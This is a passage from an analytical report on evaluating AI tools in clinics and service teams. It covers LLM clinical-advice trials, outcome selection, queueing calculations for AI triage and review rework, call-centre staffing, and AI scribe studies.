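The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers picked cases where the physician on site had found the original plan very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. With so few patients, the gap between 16 points and 4 could be partly due to chance. The gap is clearer in the judges' preferences. The academic doctors thought the revised plan would do less harm in about 38% of their reviews and the original in 13%. For the physicians on site, the figures were 34% and 41%.

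The results from the laboratory tests were mixed. After reading the LLM's comments, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who didn't have malaria, but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They added 27 anaemia tests, and one came back positive. The share of patients whose illness they would have missed didn't change significantly for any of the three conditions.

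Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement between the doctors to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM's comments led health workers to do more about it, and the academic doctors gave the health workers more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have judged the long-term risk better. The physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more treatment would work, or thought that it had little to do with why the patient had come. Neither group is obviously right, but the clinics' own instructions to the LLM described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease.

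The health workers judged the LLM most favorably, reporting that it had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, but they weren't good at picking out its useful advice. Of all the changes it recommended, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the third that the workers adopted. In one case, the LLM advised confirming that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria.

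In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. The study supports that conclusion less strongly than it supports its point about judges. For ethical reasons, nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study could not measure whether patients recovered. It also ran in early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

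The Nigerian results are a reason to discount the Kenyan trial's better ratings somewhat. By the end of the earlier Penda study, officers with the tool were writing longer notes, about 600 characters against 490. A reader may rate a fuller note more highly even when the patient receives the same care.

### Picking the primary outcome

An evaluation's main conclusion rests on its primary outcome. A sensible choice is the highest rung on which the study can detect the smallest improvement that would justify the tool. For a model that costs 4 cents a patient, that improvement is far smaller than halving treatment failure. An evaluator who can't enrol enough patients to detect it could go one rung down and have a second clinician re-examine a sample of patients, as in Nigeria. This costs more than reading notes, but good writing alone is much less likely to produce a good score.

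Evaluators should choose their outcomes before they see any data. If a tool has no effect and they test ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The Kenyan investigators tested many secondary outcomes without correcting for this. One significant result was that officers with the tool identified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool may have led officers to record an existing diagnosis for some patients instead of "at risk", but the result may also be due to chance.

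*A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions*, guidance from the UK's Medical Research Council, allows several primary outcomes where the theory behind a programme predicts effects in several areas. This suits a general assistant like AI Consult, which might help with infections, blood pressure and prescribing. The evaluator still has to list the outcomes in advance and account for their number in the analysis.

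It can also help to check whether a higher or lower value of an outcome is better. In the earlier Penda study, 7.9% of patients given inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If so, a clinic that used "sought care elsewhere" as its measure of failure would reward unnecessary prescriptions. The trial's definition of treatment failure might have a milder form of this problem, since it included patients who returned with unresolved symptoms.

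How long to follow patients depends on how quickly the tool could make a difference. Fourteen days is reasonable for infections, which were the most common diagnoses in the Kenyan trial, but too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. If she had missed it and the child had stayed well for two weeks, a 14-day measure would have recorded a success.

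Longer follow-up picks up more events unrelated to the visit, and more patients become unreachable. Patient loss also depends on how hard staff try to reach people. The trial's assistants kept calling every day and lost fewer than 1% of patients, while about 60% didn't respond to Penda's routine calls in the earlier study. Results can also depend on when measurement starts. In that study's first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, before Penda had made it faster and begun coaching officers to use it. An evaluation that stopped there would have missed most of the effect on the notes.

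### Balancing measures and people who wait longer

A balancing measure is an outcome that an evaluator tracks to see whether improving one thing made something else worse. For a tool that checks clinicians' work, an obvious balancing measure is their time. In the earlier Penda study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes of an officer's time with the tool and 13.0 without. If an officer had been busy 70% of the time before, the same patients would now keep her busy about 88% of the time (treating the medians as averages), and more patients would be waiting. In the later trial, consultations took 11 minutes in both groups. One possible reason for the difference is that in the earlier study, Penda gave officers their own scores for acting on red alerts, ranked against their colleagues', while the trial added no incentives. The studies may also have timed visits differently.

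In Nigeria, the number of unnecessary tests was a useful balancing measure. The physicians on site counted 8.0 tests per 100 patients that were unlikely to help in the original plans, and 10.2 in the revised ones. This increase would not have been visible in their overall ratings of the plans, which barely changed.

An average can hide harm to particular people. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) studied clinics that book two patients into one slot in case one doesn't come. A model predicts who is likely to miss an appointment, and the scheduling software puts those patients into the double-booked slots or right after them. This minimises a weighted total of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. At the large specialty clinic that supplied the data, Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments, so this standard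 method made them wait about 30% longer than other patients.

This can happen even when the predictions are correct. A patient who turns up on time waits longer because other people with similar records often don't come. The clinic might not notice. Suppose that everyone waited 22 minutes before the software arrived, and that afterwards four fifths of patients wait 20 minutes and one fifth wait 26. The average falls to 21.2 minutes, so the clinic reports an improvement even though a fifth of patients wait four minutes longer.

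Samorani and colleagues removed the gap by having the software minimise the waiting time of the racial group predicted to wait longest, instead of everyone's total waiting time. The schedule remained about as efficient overall. Methods that ignored race didn't produce a schedule that was both fair and efficient, so a clinic that declines to record race may be unable to fix the problem or even detect it.

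An evaluator should report waits separately for the groups that could lose out, and report the longest waits as well as the average. Each group is smaller than the whole sample, so these comparisons have less statistical power. The Medical Research Council's guidance recommends planning them in advance even when they are too small to be conclusive on their own, because later researchers can combine them with results from other studies.

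### What output measures are good for

Output measures are still necessary. If the Kenyan investigators had counted only treatment failures, they would have had a null result and no idea what to fix. Because they also reviewed the alerts, they know that most of the advice was sound and that officers often didn't follow it fully, a problem a better model would do little to solve.

Penda had used a similar measure to find faults within weeks. Its managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved, which they called "left in red". In the first month, this share was only slightly lower for officers who could see the alerts than for those who couldn't. Managers also watched officers at work and found that the software was too slow to give advice in time. Some officers were writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda sped up the software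 and coached the officers. The share then fell to 20% for officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% for those without it.

Reading outputs can also reveal dangers that are too rare to show up in patient outcomes. The trial's experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 11 of them unsafe and inappropriate. A hospital would want to know about those 11 even if no patient had come to harm, and no trial of a practical size would detect them by counting deaths.

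The output measure has to match what staff experience. *AI Monitoring*, from the US-based Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model for predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model passed the usual test of how well it ranked patients by risk, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. Staff who get ten alerts a week and see one or two come true soon stop reading them. Measuring positive predictive value, the share of alerts that prove correct, would have revealed the problem before anyone had to wait for readmission figures.

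Output measures are also getting cheaper because LLMs can do the grading. In the earlier Penda study, physicians rated 5,666 visits, and two physicians often disagreed about whether the same visit contained an error. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more often than they agreed with each other, and it could grade every visit. But its grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suspect that the gap is partly because an LLM had also prompted the officers while they wrote the notes, which may have brought the notes closer to what an LLM would rate as good care. They recommend checking LLM grades against physicians' on a sample of cases.

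## Calculating how AI triage changes waiting times

Before anyone installs AI triage software, an evaluator can estimate how much it would change waiting times. The calculation needs five numbers: how often cases arrive, how long each takes to read, how common the condition is, and the model's sensitivity and specificity. The arrival rate and reading time often matter more than the model's accuracy.

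### A queue with two priorities

In a priority queue, workers take higher-class cases first, regardless of when they arrived. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) used a priority queue in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* to model software that moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorised the first such product, for strokes, in 2018.

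In the model, scans arrive at random at rate λ, π is the prevalence of the disease, and Se and Sp are the software's sensitivity and specificity. Flagged scans then arrive at the rate

λ₊ = [π·Se + (1−π)(1−Sp)]λ

The first term is the diseased cases that the software catches, and the second is its false alarms. All other scans are unflagged, including those of diseased patients the software missed. The radiologist reads flagged scans first. If a flagged scan arrives while she is reading an unflagged one, she switches to it and later resumes the unflagged scan where she stopped.

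In the simplest version, there is one radiologist, and reading times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so c² = 1. With this distribution, the time already spent on a scan doesn't help predict how much longer it will take.

Unflagged scans never hold up flagged ones, so the flagged scans form a queue of their own. Their utilisation, ρ₊, is λ₊ times 10 minutes, and the waiting formula for a single worker gives:

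flagged wait = 10ρ₊/(1−ρ₊) minutes

Little's law gives the unflagged wait. The average number of scans in the department, counting the one on the screen, is ρ/(1−ρ). Changing the order doesn't affect this number, because the radiologist finishes scans at the same rate whichever ones she reads. Of these, ρ₊/(1−ρ₊) are flagged, which leaves (ρ−ρ₊)/[(1−ρ₊)(1−ρ)] unflagged. Dividing by the arrival rate of unflagged scans gives their average time in the department, and subtracting the 10 minutes of reading gives:

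unflagged wait = 10/[(1−ρ₊)(1−ρ)] − 10 minutes

The waiting time includes any time a half-read scan spends on hold. The mean wait for diseased cases is Se times the flagged wait plus (1−Se) times the unflagged wait, where Se is the AI's sensitivity. Thompson and colleagues use a more complex method that can also handle emergencies, two radiologists and unequal reading times.

### A busy department and a quiet one

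In the following example, calculated for this report, 10% of cases have the disease, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The model flags 18% of cases, and half of those flags are correct.

| Mean wait in minutes | 5 cases an hour | 1.8 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Any case, without triage | 50.0 | 4.3 |
| Flagged cases | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Unflagged cases | 60.6 | 5.1 |
| Cases with the disease | 7.6 | 1.0 |
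| Cases without the disease | 54.7 | 4.6 |
| All cases, with triage | 50.0 | 4.3 |

Triage doesn't change the average wait over all cases, because the radiologist has the same amount of reading to do. It shortens the wait for some cases and lengthens it for others. In the busy department, each case with the disease that the software looks for waits 42 minutes less on average. For every such case there are nine others, which each wait about 5 minutes longer. That is a good trade if those nine can safely wait, but some of those patients may have another urgent problem that the software doesn't look for.

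The 7.6 minutes is an average over two groups of diseased patients with very different waits. The nine in ten whom the model flags wait less than two minutes on average, while the one in ten it misses wait about an hour, 11 minutes longer than without the model. At five cases an hour, the model would miss one diseased patient about every 20 hours.

In this example, the time triage saves depends more on the department's load than on the model's accuracy. In the quiet department, triage saves diseased cases about 3 minutes, and even a perfect model could save them at most the 4.3 minutes they waited before. In the busy department, triage saves them 42 minutes. Raising the sensitivity to 95% adds about 3 minutes to that saving, while an extra half a case an hour adds more than 50 minutes. Even a model with a specificity of 50% would save diseased cases 33 minutes in the busy department, about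 ten times what the better model saves in the quiet one.

Accuracy still matters. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 95% halves the number of diseased patients who wait an hour, although the mean wait reflects little of this improvement. The model with a specificity of 50% would flag over half of all cases, and the patients it missed would wait 99 minutes.

Thompson and colleagues also conclude that triage helps most in a busy, short-staffed department, as does the later journal version, *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*. However, Thompson and colleagues overstate one saving. Their text gives about an hour for a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 89% and a utilisation of 80%, but the mean wait without triage would be only 40 minutes. Their summary chart shows a saving of 36 minutes for almost the same accuracy, which agrees with the formulas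 above.

A busy department could also add a second radiologist. At five cases an hour, this would cut the mean wait from 50 minutes to about 2 for all patients, including those the model would have missed. A second radiologist costs far more than software, but a department that compares triage only with doing nothing may overlook this option.

Thompson and colleagues then estimate how the minutes saved in the reading queue affect patients' health. They take a published estimate that 3.9% of stroke patients end up with less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment starts, and scale it in proportion to the minutes saved. This assumes that each minute saved in the queue makes treatment start a minute sooner. That may be nearly true for stroke teams, but in LungIMPACT, saving 13 hours on reports did not bring CT scans forward.

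### Choosing a model by the cost of its mistakes

Under strict priority, any flagged case goes ahead of every unflagged one, no matter how long the unflagged case has waited or how unreliable the flags are. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) work out a better order and a way to choose the model. Their example is content moderation, where human reviewers check posts that may break a platform's rules. A harmful post can go viral while it waits, so they assume the harm from a delay grows with the square of the waiting time.

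A standard rule for busy queues is to always take the post for which a minute of review prevents the most further delay cost. The rule works well when reviewers know which posts are harmful, but in practice they only have the model's predictions. Lee and colleagues therefore give each predicted class the average delay cost of the posts the model puts in it, based on how often the model confuses one class with another.

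In the X-ray example, suppose that the harm from delay has a weight of 100 for a diseased case and 1 for any other. Half of the flagged cases are diseased, so their average weight is 50.5. About 1.2% of the unflagged cases are diseased, so their average is 2.2. A scheduler who assumed that all flagged cases and no unflagged cases were diseased would use 100 and 1, and would read an unflagged case first only if it had waited 100 times as long as the oldest flagged one. With the corrected weights, 23 times as long is enough, so diseased cases that the AI missed are read much sooner.

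Lee and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation with real comments from online news articles. They sorted the comments into ten classes by whether they were toxic and which of five demographic groups they mentioned. Their classifier, built on a small language model, was right 88% of the time on average but only 55% for its worst class. Compared with taking the predictions at face value, the corrected rule came about 30% closer to the delay cost of a scheduler who knew every true class.

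The same mathematics gives the lowest delay cost that any order of work could achieve with a given classifier. Dividing this by the cost with perfect predictions gives a score, where 1 is ideal and higher is worse. If all reviews take equally long, the score simplifies to

score = Σ(share of cases ÷ average delay cost) with perfect predictions / the same sum with the classifier's predictions

where each sum runs over the predicted classes. The table, calculated for this report from their formula, assumes that 10% of posts are toxic and that delay is 20 times as costly for those.

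| Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Delay cost compared with perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (flags nothing) | 100% | 90% | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 94.4% | 90% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.3 times |
| 95% | 80% | 81.5% | 1.3 times |

The first three classifiers are equally accurate, although one does nothing. The fourth is wrong nearly twice as often as the third but causes about the same delay, because most of its extra mistakes are false alarms, which add little delay here. A team that chose on accuracy alone could easily choose the wrong classifier.

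The differences in the moderation simulation were smaller. Lee and colleagues trained 500 variants of their classifier and found that the scores of variants with similar accuracy differed by up to 15–20%. Picking the variant with the best score lowered delay costs by only 2–3% compared with more conventional training. The method therefore seems more useful for avoiding a bad classifier than for improving a good one. It assumes that the queue is close to full utilisation, and it requires someone to set the cost of each kind of delay.

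Another approach is to train the model on the cost of waiting. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) describes a simulation by Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem that used 112,120 chest X-rays and clinicians' rankings of how urgent 13 lung conditions are. One model predicted the condition, which determined the patient's priority. The other assigned the priority directly, and its total waiting costs were over 30% lower. The two approaches would do equally well only if the diagnoses were always right.

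Both methods assume that the harm from delay is known in advance. For a social media post, that harm depends on how many people will see it, which nobody knows when the post joins the queue. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be better to delay reviewing a post until its popularity is clearer. A new video might go viral or might get no more viewers after an hour. If reviewers always check new videos first, they spend time on many that would have faded anyway, while other posts pile up. The paper's rule accounts for the option of reviewing a video later. In simulations with real viewing histories from YouTube and invented probabilities of a violation, the rule needed 11–20% fewer reviewer hours than existing rules to prevent the same number of harmful views. Two of the four researchers work at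 Meta, which would benefit from such a rule. Hospital patients' conditions also change while they wait, so a priority set on arrival can become outdated.

### If the radiologist finishes her scan first

Thompson and colleagues assume that a flagged scan interrupts the one being read, because many products' designers expect radiologists to read flagged cases immediately. They acknowledge that some radiologists would rather finish the current scan first. If radiologists do that, flagged scans in the busy department wait 9.8 minutes instead of 1.8, and diseased cases wait 14.7 instead of 7.6. Triage still saves diseased cases 35 minutes. In the quiet department, the saving drops from about 3 minutes to 1, because most of the remaining wait is for the radiologist to finish the current scan.

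The model leaves out the time lost to interruptions. Suppose the radiologist needs two minutes to find her place again after each one. In the busy department, this would raise her utilisation from 83% to about 85% and the mean wait over all cases from 50 minutes to about 60, so triage would increase overall waiting as well as redistribute it among cases.

Changing the order of work may slow radiologists down. *Discretionary Task Ordering*, an analysis of 2.4 million radiological diagnoses, found that doctors tended to group similar cases and read the quick ones first, and that departing from the assigned order reduced their productivity. The doctors chose those changes themselves, so software that reorders the list for them might not have the same effect.

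The formulas describe a radiologist who always follows the software's order, but staff may not. Ding et al., in *Patient Prioritization in ED Triage Systems*, found that emergency staff generally saw patients of the same urgency in order of arrival, but followed this order less strictly for patients who had waited beyond a certain time.

### If arrivals come in waves

The formulas also give long-run averages for a constant arrival rate. At five cases an hour, a queue that starts empty takes about a day to approach its average wait of 50 minutes, and few departments have a constant arrival rate for that long. If the radiologist clears her list every evening, waits are shorter than the formula predicts, so triage can save less time. But a department with a moderate daily average and a severe afternoon rush may gain more than the formula would predict from its average load.

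A rush can also change the mix of cases. Lee and colleagues cite trending news and coordinated attempts to flood a platform with toxic posts as examples. The classifier's error rates may then shift when the queue is longest, so a score based on last month's data could be misleading. Simulation can handle changing arrival rates. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) uses simulation alongside formulas for departments with several triage tools in one queue, but still assumes that AI doesn't change reading times.

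### If the flags change how long reading takes

The assumption about reading time may be the weakest. A radiologist who disagrees with the software may look again, check earlier scans and explain her decision in the report. Cai and Zychlinski (2025), in *When AI Is Not Enough*, call this an anchoring effect and model it by making misclassified cases take longer to read. The next table, calculated for this report, does the same for the busy department, where the model misclassifies 10% of cases. Correctly classified cases still take 10 minutes.

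| Reading time for misclassified cases | Mean wait, with the disease | Mean wait, without the disease | Mean wait, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 55 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 85 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 22 minutes | 29 minutes | 208 minutes | 190 minutes |
| 30 minutes | No limit | No limit | No limit |

At 15 minutes, the average case takes only half a minute longer to read, but the mean wait over all cases rises by more than half. At 22 minutes, diseased cases still wait less than the 50 minutes they would without triage, but other cases wait about four times as long as they would without it. At 30 minutes, the work fills the radiologist's time. She still reads flagged cases promptly, but the unflagged list, which includes the patients the AI missed, keeps growing.

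Cai and Zychlinski reach a similar conclusion with four radiologists. When misclassified cases took 2.2 times as long, the net benefit in their model could turn negative, and they suggest that a department might then do better without AI triage. The negative figure doesn't show this by itself, because their net benefit includes a reward for every AI error that a radiologist corrects, and a department without AI has no such errors but still has waiting costs. The reward also means that a more sensitive model can get a lower score, because it leaves fewer errors to correct. Cai and Zychlinski also assumed the slowdown of 2.2 times rather than measuring it.

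The time triage takes also matters. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022) studied services in which somebody has to investigate each case before assigning it a priority. Cai and Zychlinski report that Sun and colleagues found triage suits moderate loads better than high ones, the reverse of the FDA researchers' result. The difference is probably that the investigation adds to the wait, whereas software sorts a scan almost instantly. If a radiologist has to open and confirm every alert before the scan moves up the list, AI triage loses some of that advantage, especially in busy departments, where it looked most promising.

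## Calculating the checking work AI creates and the staff it needs

When an AI tool drafts replies, reports or decisions, staff who used to write them check the drafts instead, and later fix the mistakes they missed. An evaluator has to count this checking and fixing as part of each case to find out whether the tool shortens a queue or lets a team manage with fewer people.

### Review time plus rework

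In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a team receives cases at random and handles each one either manually or with AI. The AI produces a draft at almost no cost in human time, and a reviewer spends r hours checking it. With probability p(r), an error gets past the review and the same team later has to put it right. This rework takes μ_R hours on average, so the mean human time for a case handled with AI is

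r + p(r)·μ_R

A longer review lets fewer errors through, but each extra minute catches fewer than the one before, and some errors may survive any amount of checking. Bartolucci and Vivo write this as

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

where p₀ is the probability of a costly error if nobody checks the draft, p∞ is the probability of one that no review would catch, and κ measures how good the reviewer is at finding errors.

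In their main example, a manual case takes one hour on average, and c² is 0.10. With AI, the review takes 30 minutes, and 15% of cases need rework averaging 2 hours 20 minutes. The mean is then 0.85 hours, or 51 minutes. But c² rises to 1.25, because most cases take exactly 30 minutes and the rest take nearly three hours on average. The waiting formula for a single worker gives these mean waits:

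| Cases an hour | Manual | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 hours | 0.71 hours |
| 0.76 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.9 | 4.95 hours | 3.11 hours |

At half a case an hour, AI saves nine minutes of work on the average case but makes it wait about nine minutes longer. Above 0.76 cases an hour, the manual team is so close to overload that the work saved outweighs the effect of the unevenness.

### When a shorter average means a longer wait

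AI shortens the mean wait only if

(1 + c² with AI) / (1 + c² manual) < (manual mean / AI mean)² × (1 − ρ with AI) / (1 − ρ manual)

The left side measures how much more uneven the work becomes. The right side measures how much extra unevenness the queue can absorb, given the time saved and the spare capacity it creates. In the example, the left side is 2.05. The right side is 1.59 at half a case an hour, which is too small, and 3.25 at 0.9 cases an hour, which is large enough.

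Preventing errors can shorten the queue more than speeding up the review, because long cases cause so much of the waiting. In the example, when cases arrive at half a case an hour, the mean wait is 33 minutes manually and 42 with AI. In calculations for this report, halving the review to 15 minutes, without letting more errors through, cuts the mean time per case to 36 minutes and the wait to 27. In the same calculations, halving the share of cases that need rework instead cuts the mean time only to about 40 minutes, but it cuts the wait to 21.

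The example somewhat overstates the harm to customers because it counts only the wait until a reviewer picks up the case. Customers care about when the work is finished, and the work itself takes less time with AI. At an arrival rate of half a case an hour, the average turnaround is 1.55 hours manually and 1.56 hours with AI. AI doesn't lengthen the average turnaround by more than about a minute at any arrival rate.

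The formula also treats a review and its rework as one long job, although an error may come back days later and rejoin the queue. If rework arrives as a separate job, the average case waits about 38 minutes instead of 42, counting both waits for cases that queue twice. So a lower mean time can still fail to shorten the queue, but with these numbers the loss is small.

Bartolucci and Vivo also find that using AI for only some cases never beats both using it for all cases and using it for none. If AI lengthens the wait at a given load, each additional case handled with AI lengthens it further. This result assumes that all cases are alike. A real team could give the AI its routine cases and handle the unusual ones manually, which might well beat both alternatives.

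### Rescuing an overloaded team

If cases arrive faster than a team can handle them manually, AI can stop the backlog from growing only if review and rework together take less time than manual work, and if the team uses AI for enough of its cases. The share has to exceed

(λ × manual mean − C) / [λ × (manual mean − AI mean)]

where C is the number of hours of work the team can do per hour. The top line is the team's shortfall, and the bottom line is what it would save by using AI for everything.

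Suppose one worker receives 1.1 cases an hour, with the same service times as before. Without AI, she falls behind by 0.1 hours of work every hour. Using AI for every case would save 0.165 hours of work per hour, so she needs to use it for at least 61% of cases to keep up. Even then, the queue may be very long. The mean wait would settle at about 26 hours if she used AI for 80% of cases, and about 14 hours if she used it for all of them. At 1.2 cases an hour, she would fall behind even if she used AI for every case.

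An evaluator who counted only the review would think that AI halved the work, and would put the necessary share at 18% instead of 61%. This mistake is easy to make when another department or the customers do the repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI then appears to create capacity when the organisation has only moved the work elsewhere.

C should also measure the hours of the people in shortest supply, often a few senior staff. AI might take over much of the drafting that junior staff used to do but give senior staff more to check, as can happen with code review in software teams. Total working hours would then fall while the queue for senior approval grew.

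### Why busy reviewers check less

So far, every review has taken the same time. In practice, reviewers look harder at drafts that seem suspicious, and Bartolucci and Vivo work out how long a sensible reviewer would spend on each. An extra minute of checking reduces the expected loss from errors but delays every case behind it. Let K be the loss if an error escapes, and θ the cost to the queue of an hour of the reviewer's time. She should stop when the remaining probability of an error falls to

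θ / (κK)

and should pass any draft that starts below this threshold without checking it. A longer queue generally makes her time more valuable and raises θ. More drafts then go through unchecked, and the others get less attention.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workflows with the same arrival rate, one of which has more risky drafts. The threshold for checking a draft is an 11% chance of error in the safer workflow and 33% in the riskier one, because the risky drafts take up more time and lengthen the queue. By their formula, a draft with a one-in-five chance of containing an error gets 19 minutes of checking in the safer workflow and none in the riskier one. In both cases, the reviewer is weighing the risk of an error against other people's waiting time.

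This weakens the earlier finding that AI helps busy teams, because that finding assumed a review always takes 30 minutes. Suppose staff cut reviews to 20 minutes at 0.9 cases an hour. If the share of cases needing rework then rose from 15% to 24%, the mean wait would be as long as with manual work, even though the average case would still take six minutes less. An evaluation that measured review only in a quiet month could miss this effect.

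A predictable threshold also makes fraud easier. Someone who learns which insurance claims get little scrutiny can submit false ones that look just safe enough to avoid a closer check. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest adding random checks.

Congestion has a similar effect in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026). Doctors in its model either confirm an AI diagnosis in five minutes, with 90% accuracy, or make their own in ten minutes, with 95% accuracy. Confirming becomes more attractive as waiting costs rise, and independent diagnosis becomes more attractive as errors become more harmful. In the standard example, 50 patients arrive per hour, and the cheapest option for the platform is to have five doctors confirm AI diagnoses. Independent diagnosis would need at least nine doctors.

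In Xiao's model, errors cost money but don't lead to return visits. Each hour, quick confirmation saves 250 minutes of doctors' time and produces 2.5 more errors, so each extra error would have to take up 100 minutes of a doctor's time to cancel the saving. That seems like a lot for an error in a typical online consultation, but not for a missed serious illness.

### Logs that would test the model

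Bartolucci and Vivo's model is theory with illustrative numbers, and they don't test it on data from a real team. To find out whether its warnings apply, a team needs to record how many cases arrive and how much human time each one takes, both before and after it introduces AI. For the AI cases, the records should include:

- when a reviewer opens and closes each draft
- whether she corrects it
- any later correction, complaint, escalation or audit, with the time it takes and the number of the original case.

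The link to the original case matters most because, without it, rework is recorded as new cases. The AI then looks faster than it is, and demand on the team seems to be rising for an unrelated reason.

Bartolucci and Vivo expect c² with AI to be the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on rare, very long cases. Suppose that in their example one case in 1,000 needed 40 hours of repair. The mean time per case would rise only from 51 minutes to 53, but with one case arriving every two hours, the mean wait would roughly double, from 42 minutes to almost an hour and a half. A pilot with 200 cases would have about an 80% chance of including no such case. Evaluators therefore need a long measurement period, and should try to find out how long the worst past errors took to repair.

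### How many people a call centre needs

A team's load is its arrival rate multiplied by its mean service time, which is also the number of people who would be busy on average if nobody ever had to wait. A team needs a margin above that number. According to Xiao, Halfin and Whitt (1981) established the usual rule for large teams:

staff = load + β × √load

The margin uses a square root because, when calls arrive at random, the number in progress typically varies by about the square root of the load. A manager chooses β based on how long customers may wait. The table, calculated for this report, uses β = 1 and rounds up to whole people.

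| | Calls to staff per hour | Minutes per call | Load | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 6 | 100 | 110 |
| AI takes 20% of calls, and the rest are as short as before | 800 | 6 | 80 | 89 |
| AI takes 20%, and the rest average 7 minutes | 800 | 7 | 93.3 | 103 |
| A quarter of the diverted callers ring back | 850 | 7 | 99.2 | 110 |
| Half of them ring back | 900 | 7 | 105 | 116 |

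Before AI, with 110 staff, just under a quarter of callers wait, and the mean wait over all callers is about nine seconds.

AI tends to take the simplest calls, so its share of the calls is larger than its share of the work. For the remaining calls to average seven minutes, the 200 diverted calls, a fifth of the total, must have averaged only two minutes each, or less than 7% of the work. The centre can therefore spare seven people. A manager going by the share of calls might expect to spare 21, about a fifth of the staff, as in the table's second row.

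If a quarter of the diverted callers ring back because the AI didn't solve their problem, the centre needs all 110 people again. If it has already cut the team to 103, the mean wait will be over a minute. If half of the diverted callers ring back, 103 people can't keep up, and the queue grows until callers give up. The number of calls the AI answered would be the same in all these cases.

The rule also shows that dividing a team increases the number of staff needed. Suppose the AI asks callers what they need and passes each one to one of four specialist teams of equal size. With a load of 25, each team needs 30 people, so the centre needs 120 instead of 110. Specialists would have to be quicker than generalists to make up for this.

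The margin covers random variation around a correct forecast, but not errors in the forecast or time staff spend on breaks or in training. If the load is 5% higher than expected, it uses up half of the ten-person margin.

### Whether saved minutes become extra visits

AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note, are a good test of whether saving time increases capacity. A doctor who finishes a note early may have no patient to see until the next appointment, whereas a call centre worker who finishes early can take the next call.

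*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial in *NEJM AI*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two scribes or continue their usual practice for two months. Physicians with the scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence intervals overlap considerably, so the trial doesn't establish that Nabla saves more time. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which limited the time either product could save. Survey scores for burnout and workload improved with both, although the investigators want larger trials to confirm this.

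The trial focused on note time and how physicians felt. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (*JAMA*, April 2026), examined whether clinicians with a scribe also saw more patients. The study followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received a scribe. The researchers compared changes in clinicians' work after they got a scribe with changes over the same months among clinicians without one.

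| Change associated with the scribe | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes, per 8 scheduled patient hours | 16.0 minutes less | 13.7 to 18.3 less |
| All work in the records system, per 8 scheduled patient hours | 13.4 minutes less | 9.1 to 17.7 less |
| Work in the records system outside scheduled hours, per 8 scheduled patient hours | 3.1 minutes less | 6.8 less to 0.5 more |
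| Visits per week | 0.49 more | 0.17 to 0.81 more |

Some of the time saved on notes seems to have gone into other work in the records system, such as checking the draft or answering patients' messages. For a clinician with three eight-hour clinic days a week, the second row amounts to about 40 minutes a week. Visits rose by 1.7%, and if a visit takes 30 minutes, the additional visits used about 15 of those 40 minutes.

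Groups that saved more time also added more visits in some comparisons but not in others. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 39 minutes of work in the records system per eight scheduled hours and had 1.9 more visits a week, while attending physicians saved 8 minutes and had 0.24 more visits, an increase that could be chance. Residents saved the most time and added the most visits, though only 37 of them had a scribe. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved more time and added more visits than those who used it less. The pattern didn't hold across specialties. Primary care clinicians saved 25 minutes, but their 0.18 extra visits could easily be chance, while clinicians in medical specialties saved only 10 minutes and had 0.67 more visits. The two groups' intervals for extra visits overlap, so the difference in visits may not be real.

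The overall gain in visits was probably small because the number of visits depends on the appointment schedule. None of the five systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe. Sixteen minutes spread over a day of appointments also doesn't leave a gap long enough for another patient. A clinic that wanted more visits would have to change its schedule and then check whether clinicians made up the time by working in the evening.

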